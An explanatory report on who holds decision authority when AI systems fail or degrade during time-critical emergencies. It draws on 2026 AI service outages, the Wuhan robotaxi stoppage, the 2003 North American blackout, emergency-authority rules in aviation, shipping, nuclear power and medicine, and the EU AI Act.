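# Decision authority in emergencies when AI systems are unavailable

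## What it means to lose an AI system in an emergency

Hospitals, electricity grids, dispatch centres and vehicle fleets now use AI systems to advise people or to act directly, sometimes when minutes matter. An AI system is unavailable if people can't use it, or shouldn't trust it, at the moment they need it. The loss matters most in a time-critical event, where harm grows so quickly that waiting for the normal decision process would make it worse. Someone then has to decide without the system, and others have to accept that person's decision authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision and have others carry it out. The person, procedure or second system that takes over is called the fallback.

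On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the most widely used AI services failed within about 80 minutes. Errors on Anthropic's Claude began to climb at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. They affected the Claude website, two work tools (Claude Code and Claude Cowork) and the API, through which other companies' products call the model. Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, went down at 6:30 for three and a half hours on the web, phones and the social network X. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex followed at about 7:43. Anthropic's outage ended at 9:16 and OpenAI's at 9:55. Single outages are common, as Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but it is unusual for all three services to fail together.

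Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports a separate explanation from each company. Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue", SpaceXAI an outage at its Memphis compute centre, and OpenAI a routing error, which it fixed at about 8:17 before a further spell of errors. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them, in a statement that appears in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, which suggests a possible link, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed one. Some users on X guessed that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI didn't give that explanation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping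 Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from a shared dependency that public status pages don't show.

### Advice and action

What a failure takes away depends on whether the AI system advises a person or acts by itself.

Software that reads medical scans has an advisory role. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) describes clinics that have rebuilt their work around it, so that results that used to take several weeks now arrive within seconds, while the patient is still in the room. If the software stops, the scan still exists and the clinician has the same right to decide as before, but the clinic loses speed and perhaps a second opinion.

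On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxi service stopped in live traffic across the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number at 100 or more, while 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written a hundred days later, puts it at 80 to 100. The latter also describes several rear-end collisions, though police reported no injuries. It says some passengers waited nearly two hours on an elevated road, where the SOS button and seat-back phone brought no effective help, until traffic police got them out. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger, whose screen promised staff within five minutes. Ten minutes passed, and an agent who answered the SOS call blamed the network and told the passenger to get out, which was possible because the door could be opened.

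The cars had apparently done what their designers intended. 凤凰网科技 traces the stop to a break in communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to halt on the spot. Police said only "system failure" in their preliminary finding, and as of early September Baidu had not published a specific cause. Engineers call this kind of halt a safe state, which equipment enters automatically to limit harm. Stopping on a ring road at night may prevent some harm, but it also endangers the passengers and the drivers coming up behind. Unlike the clinic, the cars had nobody on board whose job was to take over.

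### How a system becomes unavailable

An outage is the simplest case. The computers that run the model fail, as they did in Memphis, and everyone who depends on them gets an error message.

When a connection fails, the model may be working properly but unreachable. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 23 July 2026 a maintenance failure at a network provider disrupted traffic into and out of one region that serves ChatGPT. Service first recovered at 11:16 a.m., but the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks (floods of junk traffic meant to overwhelm a site) then caused a second wave of disruption. Service fully recovered at 2:26 p.m., nearly seven hours after the disruption began. A hospital or dispatch centre could also lose its connection because of a fault in its own building. Users would see much the same thing on their screens, but local staff might be able to repair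 the fault.

Sometimes the operator switches the system off on purpose. The day after the Wuhan stop, Baidu's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended all its driverless taxis in the city. There is time to prepare the fallback when a switch-off is planned, but hardly any when it follows a fault.

A government or a supplier can also withdraw a system that its users want to keep. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended its authorisation for robotaxis for several months after the Wuhan incident and had restored it by late July. Apollo Go cars reappeared in Wuhan's outer districts in August, but FintecDaily found that some customers still waited a long time with no car to take their order. The 3 September outages lasted hours, while this withdrawal lasted about four months. A hospital that plans to cover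 a few hours' outage with overtime would need another plan for an absence of several months. Suppliers hold similar power through contracts that the final user never sees. When Musk's company leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, he wrote in a post, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that the company reserved the right to take the computing capacity back on a condition concerning Anthropic's AI. The post states this right and is not a case of its use, but a clinic whose software runs on Claude would have no say if the company did use it.

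Silent degradation is harder to deal with because the system keeps answering on time after its answers become unreliable. A regulator Macrae interviewed worried about when an algorithm "starts to decay" after a hospital applies it to a different population. A common safeguard is to hand the case to a human whenever the software's confidence is low, but one technologist rejected this because neural networks "can be highly confident *and* wrong". No error message appears, so no fallback starts until someone checks the answers against independent evidence.

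The remaining way to lose a system is for it to meet a situation its makers didn't build it for. On 4 July 2026 severe congestion trapped some of Waymo's driverless taxis in northern San Francisco. Unplanned road closures after the Golden Gate fireworks made the congestion worse, according to 箫雨, in *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应*. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that some cars ran out of charge as they idled and blocked traffic for hours. Waymo said the cars had been in fully autonomous mode throughout, so a monitor that checked only whether the driving software was running might have found nothing wrong. Medicine has the same problem. A patient representative in Macrae's study, whose condition was so rare that a consultant with 30 or 40 years' experience had never seen it, didn't expect an algorithm to do better.

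### Authority, responsibility and competence

Suppose a hospital's scan-reading software fails at 2 a.m. while a patient may be having a stroke. The junior doctor on the ward can read the scan but has no right to order the treatment. The consultant has that right but is at home and can't see the images. The medical director will have to answer for the outcome but hasn't read a brain scan in ten years. The junior doctor has competence, the ability to do the task properly; the consultant has decision authority, the right to order the treatment; and the director has responsibility, the duty to answer for what happens.

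People acquire authority, responsibility and competence in different ways, so one person can have one of them and lack the others. Authority comes from a law, a contract or a superior, and someone can transfer it by phone in seconds. Responsibility comes with a post, and it can stay with the holder even when someone else makes the decision. Competence comes from practice, so nobody can grant it during an emergency.

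A working advisory system can hide gaps in a doctor's competence. A doctor with full authority but rusty skills still gets good results because the software makes up for the missing skill. When the software stops, the doctor keeps the authority and responsibility but loses that help. Macrae's interviewees wanted clinicians to have the authority to override the system. They also wanted training as basic as "how to read an x-ray; how to read an AI", and one expert distinguished using a device from supervising a system. All of this prepares clinicians to work with a functioning AI system, which is a different skill from working without one.

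In Wuhan, authority and the ability to act were split between organisations. Traffic police had authority over the road, but that alone doesn't give an officer the means to move a driverless car. Baidu was responsible for the fleet and presumably knew best how to recover it, but its staff were elsewhere. The agent on the SOS line could offer passengers a refund and permission to leave the car.

### Why outages and emergencies coincide

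There are good reasons to think AI outages are more likely during emergencies, so even a service with little downtime may lose its AI system at a bad moment. One event can cause both the emergency and the outage. A storm that fills a dispatch centre's phone lines can also cut its power and network, and the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 put out traffic lights and left Waymo cars standing in the street. Emergencies also raise demand, since everyone turns to the same system at once. They are unusual by nature, so they're more likely than routine conditions to fall outside what the system can handle. Sometimes the loss of the AI system is itself the emergency, as it was for the drivers behind the stopped cars in Wuhan.

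Some invented numbers give a sense of how much this matters. Take a system with 99.5% availability. That is a realistic figure: Anthropic published exactly that for its API over a 90-day period, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. A year has 8,760 hours, so the system is down for 43.8 of them. Let the service face 12 emergencies a year. If outages and emergencies are independent, each emergency has a 0.005 chance of finding the system down, and

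12 × 0.005 = 0.06 coincidences a year,

or one in about 17 years. Now let one emergency in ten itself disable the AI system. Those emergencies always coincide with a loss, and the rest do so at the old rate:

12 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.005) = 1.254 coincidences a year.

That is about 21 times as many, and more than one every year.

Raising availability to 99.99% barely changes the figure, which is still 1.20. If the service instead halves the share of emergencies that disable the AI system, from one in ten to one in twenty, the figure falls to about 0.66. A backup generator or a second network line may therefore help more than a more reliable model. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and nearly the whole result depends on it, so a real service would have to estimate its own share from past power cuts, network failures and surges in demand. Even a share of one in 200 would double the figure for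 independent outages, to 0.12.

The simple calculation also treats each emergency as instantaneous. If emergencies last four hours, and the 43.8 hours of downtime come in blocks of three and a half hours (the length of Grok's outage on 3 September), the figure that assumes independence rises from 0.06 to about 0.13, because an outage can begin during an emergency. The published percentages are also rough. One reading of OpenAI's status page shows 99.26% for ChatGPT as a whole and 99.95% for conversations within it, with a warning that individual customers' availability may vary.

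A second AI provider may be a less reliable fallback than availability figures suggest. If two services were each available 99.5% of the time and failed independently, both would be down for 0.0025% of the year, or about 13 minutes. On 3 September, Claude and Grok both had problems from 6:30 to 9:16, more than twelve years' worth of that expected overlap. This doesn't prove a common cause, since "elevated errors" aren't a complete stop and choosing the most striking morning of the year exaggerates the comparison. Still, it's a reason not to assume independence, and Notebookcheck points out that outsiders can hardly tell which providers share infrastructure. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, concluded that switching models does little when several fail at once. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies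 should use several models and also have fallback workflows. For a time-critical event, the workflows seem more important.

### When a whole service depends on one system

Macrae's study raises the possibility that losing one system could disrupt everything downstream of it, not just one decision. Between August 2019 and August 2021, he carried out 40 interviews with 35 people practically involved with AI in English healthcare: 17 regulators, seven technology developers, six clinicians, three managers and two other experts. He sorted what they said using a framework he had built from the fatal collision of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018.

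One of his categories is the "failure cascade", in which a problem spreads through a system of care with few chances to intervene. Participants feared that a critical AI system might suddenly become unavailable because of a major technical failure or because the company behind it had closed. Such systems are highly specialised, and hospitals redesign whole care pathways around them, so a hospital couldn't simply switch to another. In the scan example, a clinic might see 40 patients a day and send each one home with a result and a next appointment. If it lost the software for a five-day week, 200 people would be waiting for results, the clinic might no longer employ enough human readers to clear the backlog, and treatment slots would be booked for patients whom nobody had diagnosed.

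Macrae's interviews recorded fears of cascading failures rather than observed ones. He chose his participants for their involvement with AI, nearly half of them were regulators, and the interviews predate the general-purpose models that failed on 3 September. The study doesn't show how often cascades happen or how bad they get. The mechanism is still plausible, and it depends on how tightly the rest of the service is organised around the AI system, whatever kind of AI that is.

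Participants mainly proposed giving each AI system a very specific function and routinely auditing its performance. That should help staff spot a failure, but it seems less likely to contain one. An AI system that reads scans already has a narrow function, yet its failure would still disrupt the appointments, staffing and treatment slots that depend on its speed. Some clinicians had the more promising idea of limiting AI to conditions where doctors get several chances to catch a problem. Where "there may be a narrow window when you can intervene", as one of them said, a patient could die because of a single missed diagnosis.

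## Noticing the loss and declaring it

When an AI system fails during an emergency, people can't take over from it immediately. Someone has to notice the failure and declare the system unusable, so that colleagues stop relying on it. The person with decision authority then has to hear about the declaration and rebuild a picture of the situation from other information before anyone can make a sound decision and act on it. This rebuilding is needed because the AI system may have supplied most of what that person knew.

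These steps all use up time while the harm grows. A service can take over safely if

notice + declare + tell + rebuild + decide + act < time to serious harm.

The delay starts when the emergency begins or when the system fails, whichever comes later, so a failure that staff notice and deal with before an emergency adds no delay. Some steps can overlap if enough people are on duty, so adding up the time each step takes may overestimate the total.

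Suppose an ambulance dispatch centre uses an AI system to rank waiting calls by urgency. The system fails just as someone calls about a patient who is bleeding badly and will suffer serious harm unless an ambulance arrives within 20 minutes. The table gives invented times, in minutes, for two kinds of failure.

| Step | Visible outage | Silent degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 1 | 15 |
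| Declare the system unusable | 2 | 4 |
| Tell the shift supervisor | 1 | 1 |
| Rebuild the picture | 4 | 6 |
| Decide which call comes first | 1 | 1 |
| Act (drive to the patient) | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 35 |

In the visible outage, an error message appears and the ambulance arrives with three minutes to spare. In the silent case, the system ranks the call too low, and nobody suspects a problem until the caller rings back to ask where the ambulance is. Staff then need longer to agree that the system is wrong and have to recheck the calls it has already ranked, and the ambulance arrives 15 minutes too late.

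Faster detection alone wouldn't save this patient, because the other five steps take 20 minutes. If the dispatcher could declare the system unusable in one minute, without asking anyone, those steps would take 17 minutes and leave three minutes to notice the failure. A service can work backwards like this from the time to harm to calculate how fast its checks need to be.

### Checks that catch silent degradation

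A typical uptime monitor sends the system a request at regular intervals and checks that an answer comes back quickly and in the right format. It does not check whether the answer is correct. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores credit applications. When the lender expands to a new group of customers, the model keeps scoring every application on time, but its scores for that group become less and less accurate. The lender's records show no outage. Shelby recommends monitoring the model's inputs and the calibration of its outputs, and deciding in advance how much error counts as a failure. Otherwise, staff who suspect a problem have to argue during the emergency about whether the system has failed.

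Hospitals face the same risk with tools that warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or sort patients by urgency. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, Gena Lawday, chief quality officer of UVA Community Health in Virginia, says such models can lose accuracy as patient populations or record-keeping habits change. She expects clinicians to see a gradual decline, with missed deterioration or unnecessary tests, rather than a clear moment of failure. When a sepsis tool misses a patient, the error is especially hard to notice because the screen looks the same as it would if the patient were well.

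Input monitoring compares the data going into a model with the data on which its makers tested it. If the average patient's age rises from 55 to 70, or a laboratory starts reporting a value in different units, the monitor can raise a flag before anyone knows whether the answers have got worse. This only works if the comparison data suit the hospital. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) therefore advises asking suppliers whether they validated a tool on patients like the hospital's own. Input monitoring also misses changes to the model itself, such as a supplier's update. Staff can look for those by regularly running a fixed set of cases with known answers. Unusual inputs are common in an emergency, so the monitor may raise flags just when staff have least time to investigate them.

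Calibration checks compare predictions with what happened later. Among patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20% should turn out to have it. Suppose the true share has risen to 30%. In a group of 500 such patients, staff would find about 150 cases instead of the expected 100, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. In a group of 20, they would find about six instead of the expected four, but six or more cases would occur about one time in five even if the model were perfectly calibrated. Calibration checks can therefore reveal a slow decline, though a small hospital might need months of results to be sure of it, and a doctor can't use them to judge whether tonight's answer is wrong.

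A doctor needs an independent source to notice when an AI tool is wrong. The American Hospital Association describes a case in which an AI tool's summary of a patient's record didn't match the record itself. Anyone who opened the record could have seen the error in minutes. A second model that reads the faulty summary isn't an independent source, and will probably repeat the mistake.

Parkview Health, a hospital group in Indiana, has built a read-only copy of its patient records outside the hospital network. Clinicians can open it on a phone when the main systems are down, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*. This should help staff reconstruct the situation much faster after an outage. It's less useful when the original records contain errors, because those errors reach the copy almost immediately.

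*Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* (Khashu, 2026) proposes that AI tools display confidence scores, warn about unfamiliar inputs and switch to a human-controlled mode when their performance drops. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in a trial. A neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so the scores can't replace an outside check.

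### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Staff can miss even a complete failure if its only sign is silence. That happened at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, on the afternoon of what was then North America's largest blackout. The software that failed was part of a control-room system the company had used since 1995, and it was not AI. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute.

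The alarm software stalled just after 14:14. Until then it had alerted operators, with sounds and on-screen signals, whenever important equipment changed state or passed a limit. They received no warning that the alarms had stopped. The rest of the system generally kept collecting accurate data, but an operator would have had to search many screens to spot a change.

FirstEnergy's IT staff heard of trouble long before the operators understood it. They received automatic pages when remote terminals began to fail at about 14:20, when the main server failed at 14:41, and when its backup failed at 14:54. The backup had taken over the stalled alarm program along with everything else. The IT staff didn't tell the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main server, and they believed they had fixed the problem because its diagnostics showed every expected process running. Like an uptime monitor,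 the diagnostics didn't test whether those processes were working properly. The alarms still didn't work, and nobody in IT asked the operators to check them.

By then the grid was also losing lines. At 15:05 the high-voltage Harding-Chamberlin line touched an overgrown tree and shut off, and its power shifted to the remaining lines. Contact with trees also shut off the Hanna-Juniper line at 15:32 and the Star-South Canton line at 15:41. All three were carrying less than their emergency limits.

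Outsiders repeatedly phoned FirstEnergy with correct information. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 because the Star-South Canton line had briefly shut off five minutes earlier. It called again at 15:19 to say that its own equipment at the other end of the line had confirmed this. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. Silent degradation calls for this kind of independent check, but the check failed because the operator trusted the absence of alarms more than the caller. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times between about 15:35 and 15:46 to report voltage spikes. Even when FirstEnergy's operators began to think something was wrong, they thought the fault was on someone else's system.

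At 15:42 an operator finally told the IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". About three minutes later the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency. At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis-Star line shut off, and failures spread across the region within minutes. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

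FirstEnergy's alarms failed 51 minutes before it lost its first line, and declaring the failure during that time would have had almost no downside. The emergency then lasted 60 minutes, from 15:05 to 16:05. The operators did not know for the first 36 minutes that their computers had failed, which left 24 minutes for all the remaining steps. Industry rules required them to return the grid to a secure state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, and that limit had passed before they noticed anything wrong with their tools.

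Even 24 minutes might have been too few, because the later steps would also have been slow. One operator worked across the hall from the others, and the operators kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared what callers had told them. The control room had no wall map of the grid, which many others use to see at a glance which lines are out. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely. Its plan for cutting demand was designed for an energy shortage, and staff had to go out and switch off groups of customers in turn.

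The Task Force estimated that load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers on purpose, could still have averted the blackout if it had cut 1,500 MW in the Cleveland-Akron area before 16:05:57. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon, and the region went on to lose about 41 times as much. An earlier cut could have been smaller. Investigators modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW before 15:41 and found that shedding this much load would have kept the Sammis-Star line running, though perhaps not Star-South Canton, which was already touching a tree.

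By these figures, an operator would have needed little certainty to justify cutting power. If every megawatt counts equally and the cut was sure to work, disconnecting 1,500 MW was worthwhile once the chance of losing 61,800 MW passed about 2.4%. The comparison is crude, and operators at the time had no such estimate. Accounting for duration would lower the threshold, because an outage lasting days is worse than a short controlled one.

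FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to shed load, and the responsibility under industry rules, but they didn't know they needed to. The authority of MISO, the organisation that coordinated the grid across much of the Midwest, was less clear because FirstEnergy hadn't signed the agreement that would have formalised it. The Task Force concluded that MISO should have issued instructions anyway. MISO's main tools for analysing the grid had also failed silently. They were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, partly because an analyst fixed a data problem, forgot to turn the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. The organisations involved had no shared understanding of whether they were in an emergency, so the Task Force called for common definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions, with each party's authority specified for all three.

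It also recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, and say publicly that such action isn't a sign of operator failure. Two years later, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) found the protection uneven. Canadian authorities considered their existing laws adequate. Some American state regulators had expressed the same view only informally, and the federal regulator would consider limits on liability case by case. The 2006 report required no further action but warned that fear of retaliation could stop operators from acting in time. Such protection probably wouldn't have changed the outcome in 2003, since the operators didn't know enough to face a decision about shedding load, but it matters for operators who do know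 enough and hesitate.

A degraded AI system could leave its users worse off than FirstEnergy's operators, whose screens still showed accurate readings to anyone who knew to look. The AI system may show a plausible wrong answer instead of the right one.

### Who may declare an AI tool unusable

Some health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design the off switch for an AI tool before launch, according to Bruce (2026) in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*. Health systems are also defining who may approve a tool, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* In that article, Amer Saati of the Californian group Adventist Health argues that a tool must be shown to be clinically sound and reliable before deployment. A committee that can take weeks to approve a tool is poorly suited to decide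 on withdrawing it, which may have to happen at 3 a.m.

Responsibility for AI tools is less settled after launch. Lawday told Becker's Hospital Review that most organisations have defined owners for the continuous monitoring of medicines and equipment but may have none for AI tools. Khashu, of the American hospital company HCA Healthcare, argues that someone must have the authority to modify, suspend or retire a tool, and that clinicians should be able to override its recommendations without penalty. An override protects only one patient, because the tool keeps producing recommendations for others, while retiring the tool affects the whole hospital. A ward also needs an intermediate option, a declaration that nobody should rely on the tool until someone has checked it.

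Staff can make such a declaration without switching the tool off. After 15:42 on the day of the blackout, FirstEnergy's staff discussed a full restart of the control system, which later proved to be the only way to restore the alarms. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even fewer functions during the restart. Had they declared the alarms dead instead, they would have kept the remaining functions but had to check the screens by hand. Hospitals have a similar reason to be cautious about switching tools off. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production*, Umberto Tachinardi, chief health digital officer of UC Health in Cincinnati, contrasts hospital tools with a personal chatbot, which people stop using if they don't like it.

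Declaring a loss too early takes away a working tool, slows care and adds work for staff who may already be stretched, while declaring it too late means wrong answers continue to affect decisions. Suppose setting aside a working tool for one shift does 1 unit of harm and relying on a failed one does 9. If *p* is the chance the tool has failed, relying on it does 9*p* units of harm on average and setting it aside does 1 − *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.1, so staff should set the tool aside once they think the chance of failure is above 10%. About nine in ten declarations made right at that threshold would be false alarms. Staff who live through many false alarms may start to ignore them, so a declaration should be local, brief and easy to reverse.

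The people who see an AI tool's output should have the power to declare it unusable. They can compare the output with the patient or caller they are dealing with, and persuading each extra person takes minutes. But a nurse who sees a few patients each shift is unlikely to spot a slow decline in the tool's performance that shows up only across hundreds, and some users trust a tool too much to question it. Whoever monitors the tool's inputs and calibration should therefore be able to declare it unusable too, and technical staff should have a duty to tell users about any fault at once. At FirstEnergy, the IT staff had the server warnings and the operators had the telephone calls, and either group could have worked out what was wrong much sooner with the other's information.

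One person should be enough to declare a tool unusable, but returning it to service should take two: a technician who confirms that it is running and a user who confirms that its answers are right. After FirstEnergy's restart at 15:08, a technician confirmed that the system was running, but no user checked its answers.

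## Who holds emergency authority under existing rules

Very few laws directly address who makes the decisions an AI tool used to shape once staff have declared it unusable. Aviation, shipping, nuclear power and other fields have rules about who decides when the normal procedure is too slow or doesn't fit, and a service that loses an AI system will usually have to rely on them. The drafters of these rules mostly had storms, fires and broken machinery in mind, so applying them to AI takes some interpretation.

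### Pilots, ship's masters and reactor operators

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate, without prior approval, from any of the general operating and flight rules in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must submit a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requests one.

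The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) requires a pilot who leaves an air traffic control clearance in an emergency to notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. This duty is more urgent because controllers are using the original clearance to keep other aircraft away. The Code of Federal Regulations' *In-flight emergency* rule gives the same emergency power to a drone's remote pilot, so a pilot doesn't have to be aboard to have it.

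At sea, emergency authority belongs to the master, who commands the ship. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, a mandatory rulebook from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), requires each shipping company to state in its safety procedures that the master has "overriding authority" over decisions about safety and pollution. A regulation in IMO's *Adoption of Amendments to the International Convention* (2004) bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company and anyone else from preventing or restricting a decision that the master, using professional judgement, considers necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment.

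Both texts protect the master from the people who pay for the voyage. They apply whether or not there is an emergency, and neither suspends any safety law. If a company's routing software recommends a course through bad weather, the company can't force the master to follow it at the risk of the crew's lives. The company's procedures must ensure that staff report accidents and hazardous situations and that the company investigates them. The ISM Code also requires companies to identify equipment whose sudden failure could be dangerous, and to test standby arrangements regularly. A company could reasonably treat an AI navigation tool as equipment of this kind.

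In 1982, when the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a change, its regulations did not let nuclear plants depart from their licence conditions under any circumstances. The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant's licensee take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or a technical specification, which is a binding operating limit. The licensee may do this only when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and when no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

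The company that holds the licence takes the action, but an employee of sufficient rank must approve it first. NRC's *When Licensees Depart from a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies that the approver must be at least a licensed senior operator. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a senior operator as someone licensed both to work the controls and to direct other licensed operators. The company must then notify the NRC as soon as practical, and always within one hour.

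The phrase "immediately apparent" could matter a great deal if a plant used an AI adviser to search for safe options. If the adviser were down, an option that only it would have found would presumably not be apparent to anyone in the control room, so the senior operator could still approve a departure. On this reading, losing the adviser would give the operator more legal freedom to act, even with less information.

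A newer set of NRC reactor rules still requires human approval for emergency departures from a plant's limits, even at plants that need little from their operators. *Facility licensee requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a plant to rely on an automated control system alone to refuse routine demands for more or less power that could threaten safety. But a person with the right licence must approve any emergency departure from the plant's limits.

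### Grid operators, incident commanders and clinicians

In the United States, grid operators must follow binding standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also give them power over other companies. Standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator, which runs part of the high-voltage network, to keep its area reliable by acting itself or by issuing "Operating Instructions". Generators, local distributors and others must obey these unless they physically can't, or unless obeying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Anyone who can't comply must tell the transmission operator. A reliability coordinator has similar power over a wider area.

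The same standard requires transmission operators to notify their reliability coordinator, and any neighbours they know to be affected, when control-room monitoring or assessment tools fail unexpectedly for 30 minutes or more. They must also give control-room staff the authority to approve planned maintenance on those tools. That authority could have helped FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, when IT staff restarted a server without consulting them. Another NERC standard requires a report on serious events, such as a large loss of customer supply, within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later.

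An incident commander takes charge of fires, floods and other incidents that involve several agencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *National Incident Management System* (2017) gives this person overall responsibility at the scene, including the power to set objectives and to order and release resources. The system is a common way of organising a response and confers no new legal powers. The commander's power to close a road or order an evacuation depends on local law and the appointing agency. When several agencies have jurisdiction, they can form a unified command and set objectives jointly, so an incident doesn't always have a single final authority.

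A treating clinician's emergency authority comes from a professional licence, the hospital's permission to practise there and, normally, the patient's consent. American courts generally presume consent when a patient can't give it, delay threatens life or health, and staff can't reach anyone entitled to speak for the patient in time. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects clinicians who reasonably believe that a patient lacks capacity and that treatment is in the patient's best interests. These rules govern what a clinician may do to the patient, but the hospital's own policies determine which clinician may order it.

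American rules on experimental treatment give physicians an emergency power closer to the pilot's. If a patient's life is in danger, no standard treatment is acceptable and there is no time to consult the hospital's ethics board, a physician may use an experimental drug or device but must report it to the board within five working days. If the patient can't consent, a second physician not involved in the research normally has to confirm in writing that the exception applies. If there is no time for that, the treating physician can go ahead, and an independent physician reviews the decision within five working days.

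| Who decides | What triggers the power | What the person may set aside | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in command (US) | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action | General operating and flight rules, as far as necessary | Prompt notice to controllers after leaving a clearance; a written report if the FAA requests it |
| Ship's master | The master's judgement that safety or the marine environment requires a decision | Contrary orders from the owner, charterer or company | A report to the company on any accident or hazardous situation |
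| Reactor licensee, with a senior operator's approval (US) | An immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate lawful option apparent | Licence conditions and technical specifications | Notice to the NRC within one hour |
| Grid operator (US) | A threat to the reliability of the operator's area | Other companies' operating plans, but not safety rules or the law | A report on listed events within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later |
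| Incident commander (US) | Appointment to run the response | Only what local law or the appointing agency allows | A briefing at any handover; usually a review after the incident |
| Treating clinician (US) | Danger to life or health, with no time to obtain consent | The usual need for consent, but not a known refusal | An entry in the patient's record; a report within five working days for experimental treatment |

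Every rule in the table defines the role before an emergency begins, so nobody has to invent it under pressure. The people on the spot judge whether the situation is serious enough and explain themselves to outsiders later. Even the nuclear rule, the only one that always requires prior approval, assigns that approval to someone who is normally at the plant.

A service that borrows one of these rules for its own plans has to decide which kind of authority it wants to grant. The pilot's rule mainly lets the holder break rules, while the grid standard mainly requires others to obey the holder's instructions. A hospital that wanted to give a ward doctor "a pilot's authority" would have to decide whether the doctor could break hospital policy, direct the pharmacy, the laboratory and the transport team, or do both, as an AI outage may require.

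None of these powers arises merely because a tool has failed, and the failure can take authority away. Suppose a hospital protocol lets nurses start antibiotics whenever the sepsis tool raises an alert. When the tool is down, it raises no alerts, so the nurses lose both the warning and their permission to act. The hospital could prevent this by adding a substitute trigger to the protocol in advance, such as a set combination of temperature, pulse and blood pressure.

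### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on human control of AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include tools that rank emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or sort emergency patients by urgency, and safety components in electricity supply and road traffic.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a recommendation without enough checking), disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Under Article 15, providers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy,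 including backup or fail-safe plans, so a backup plan is one way to comply but isn't required in every case.

These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as dispatch tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

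Even once they apply, Article 26's requirements will leave much of the problem unresolved. The authority they cover is over the AI system. A supervisor who may overrule a dispatch tool's ranking may not have the right to send an ambulance, and once the tool is down there is no ranking to overrule. Similarly, an overseer could meet the competence requirement by being good at spotting errors in the tool's output and still be slow at ranking forty calls by hand.

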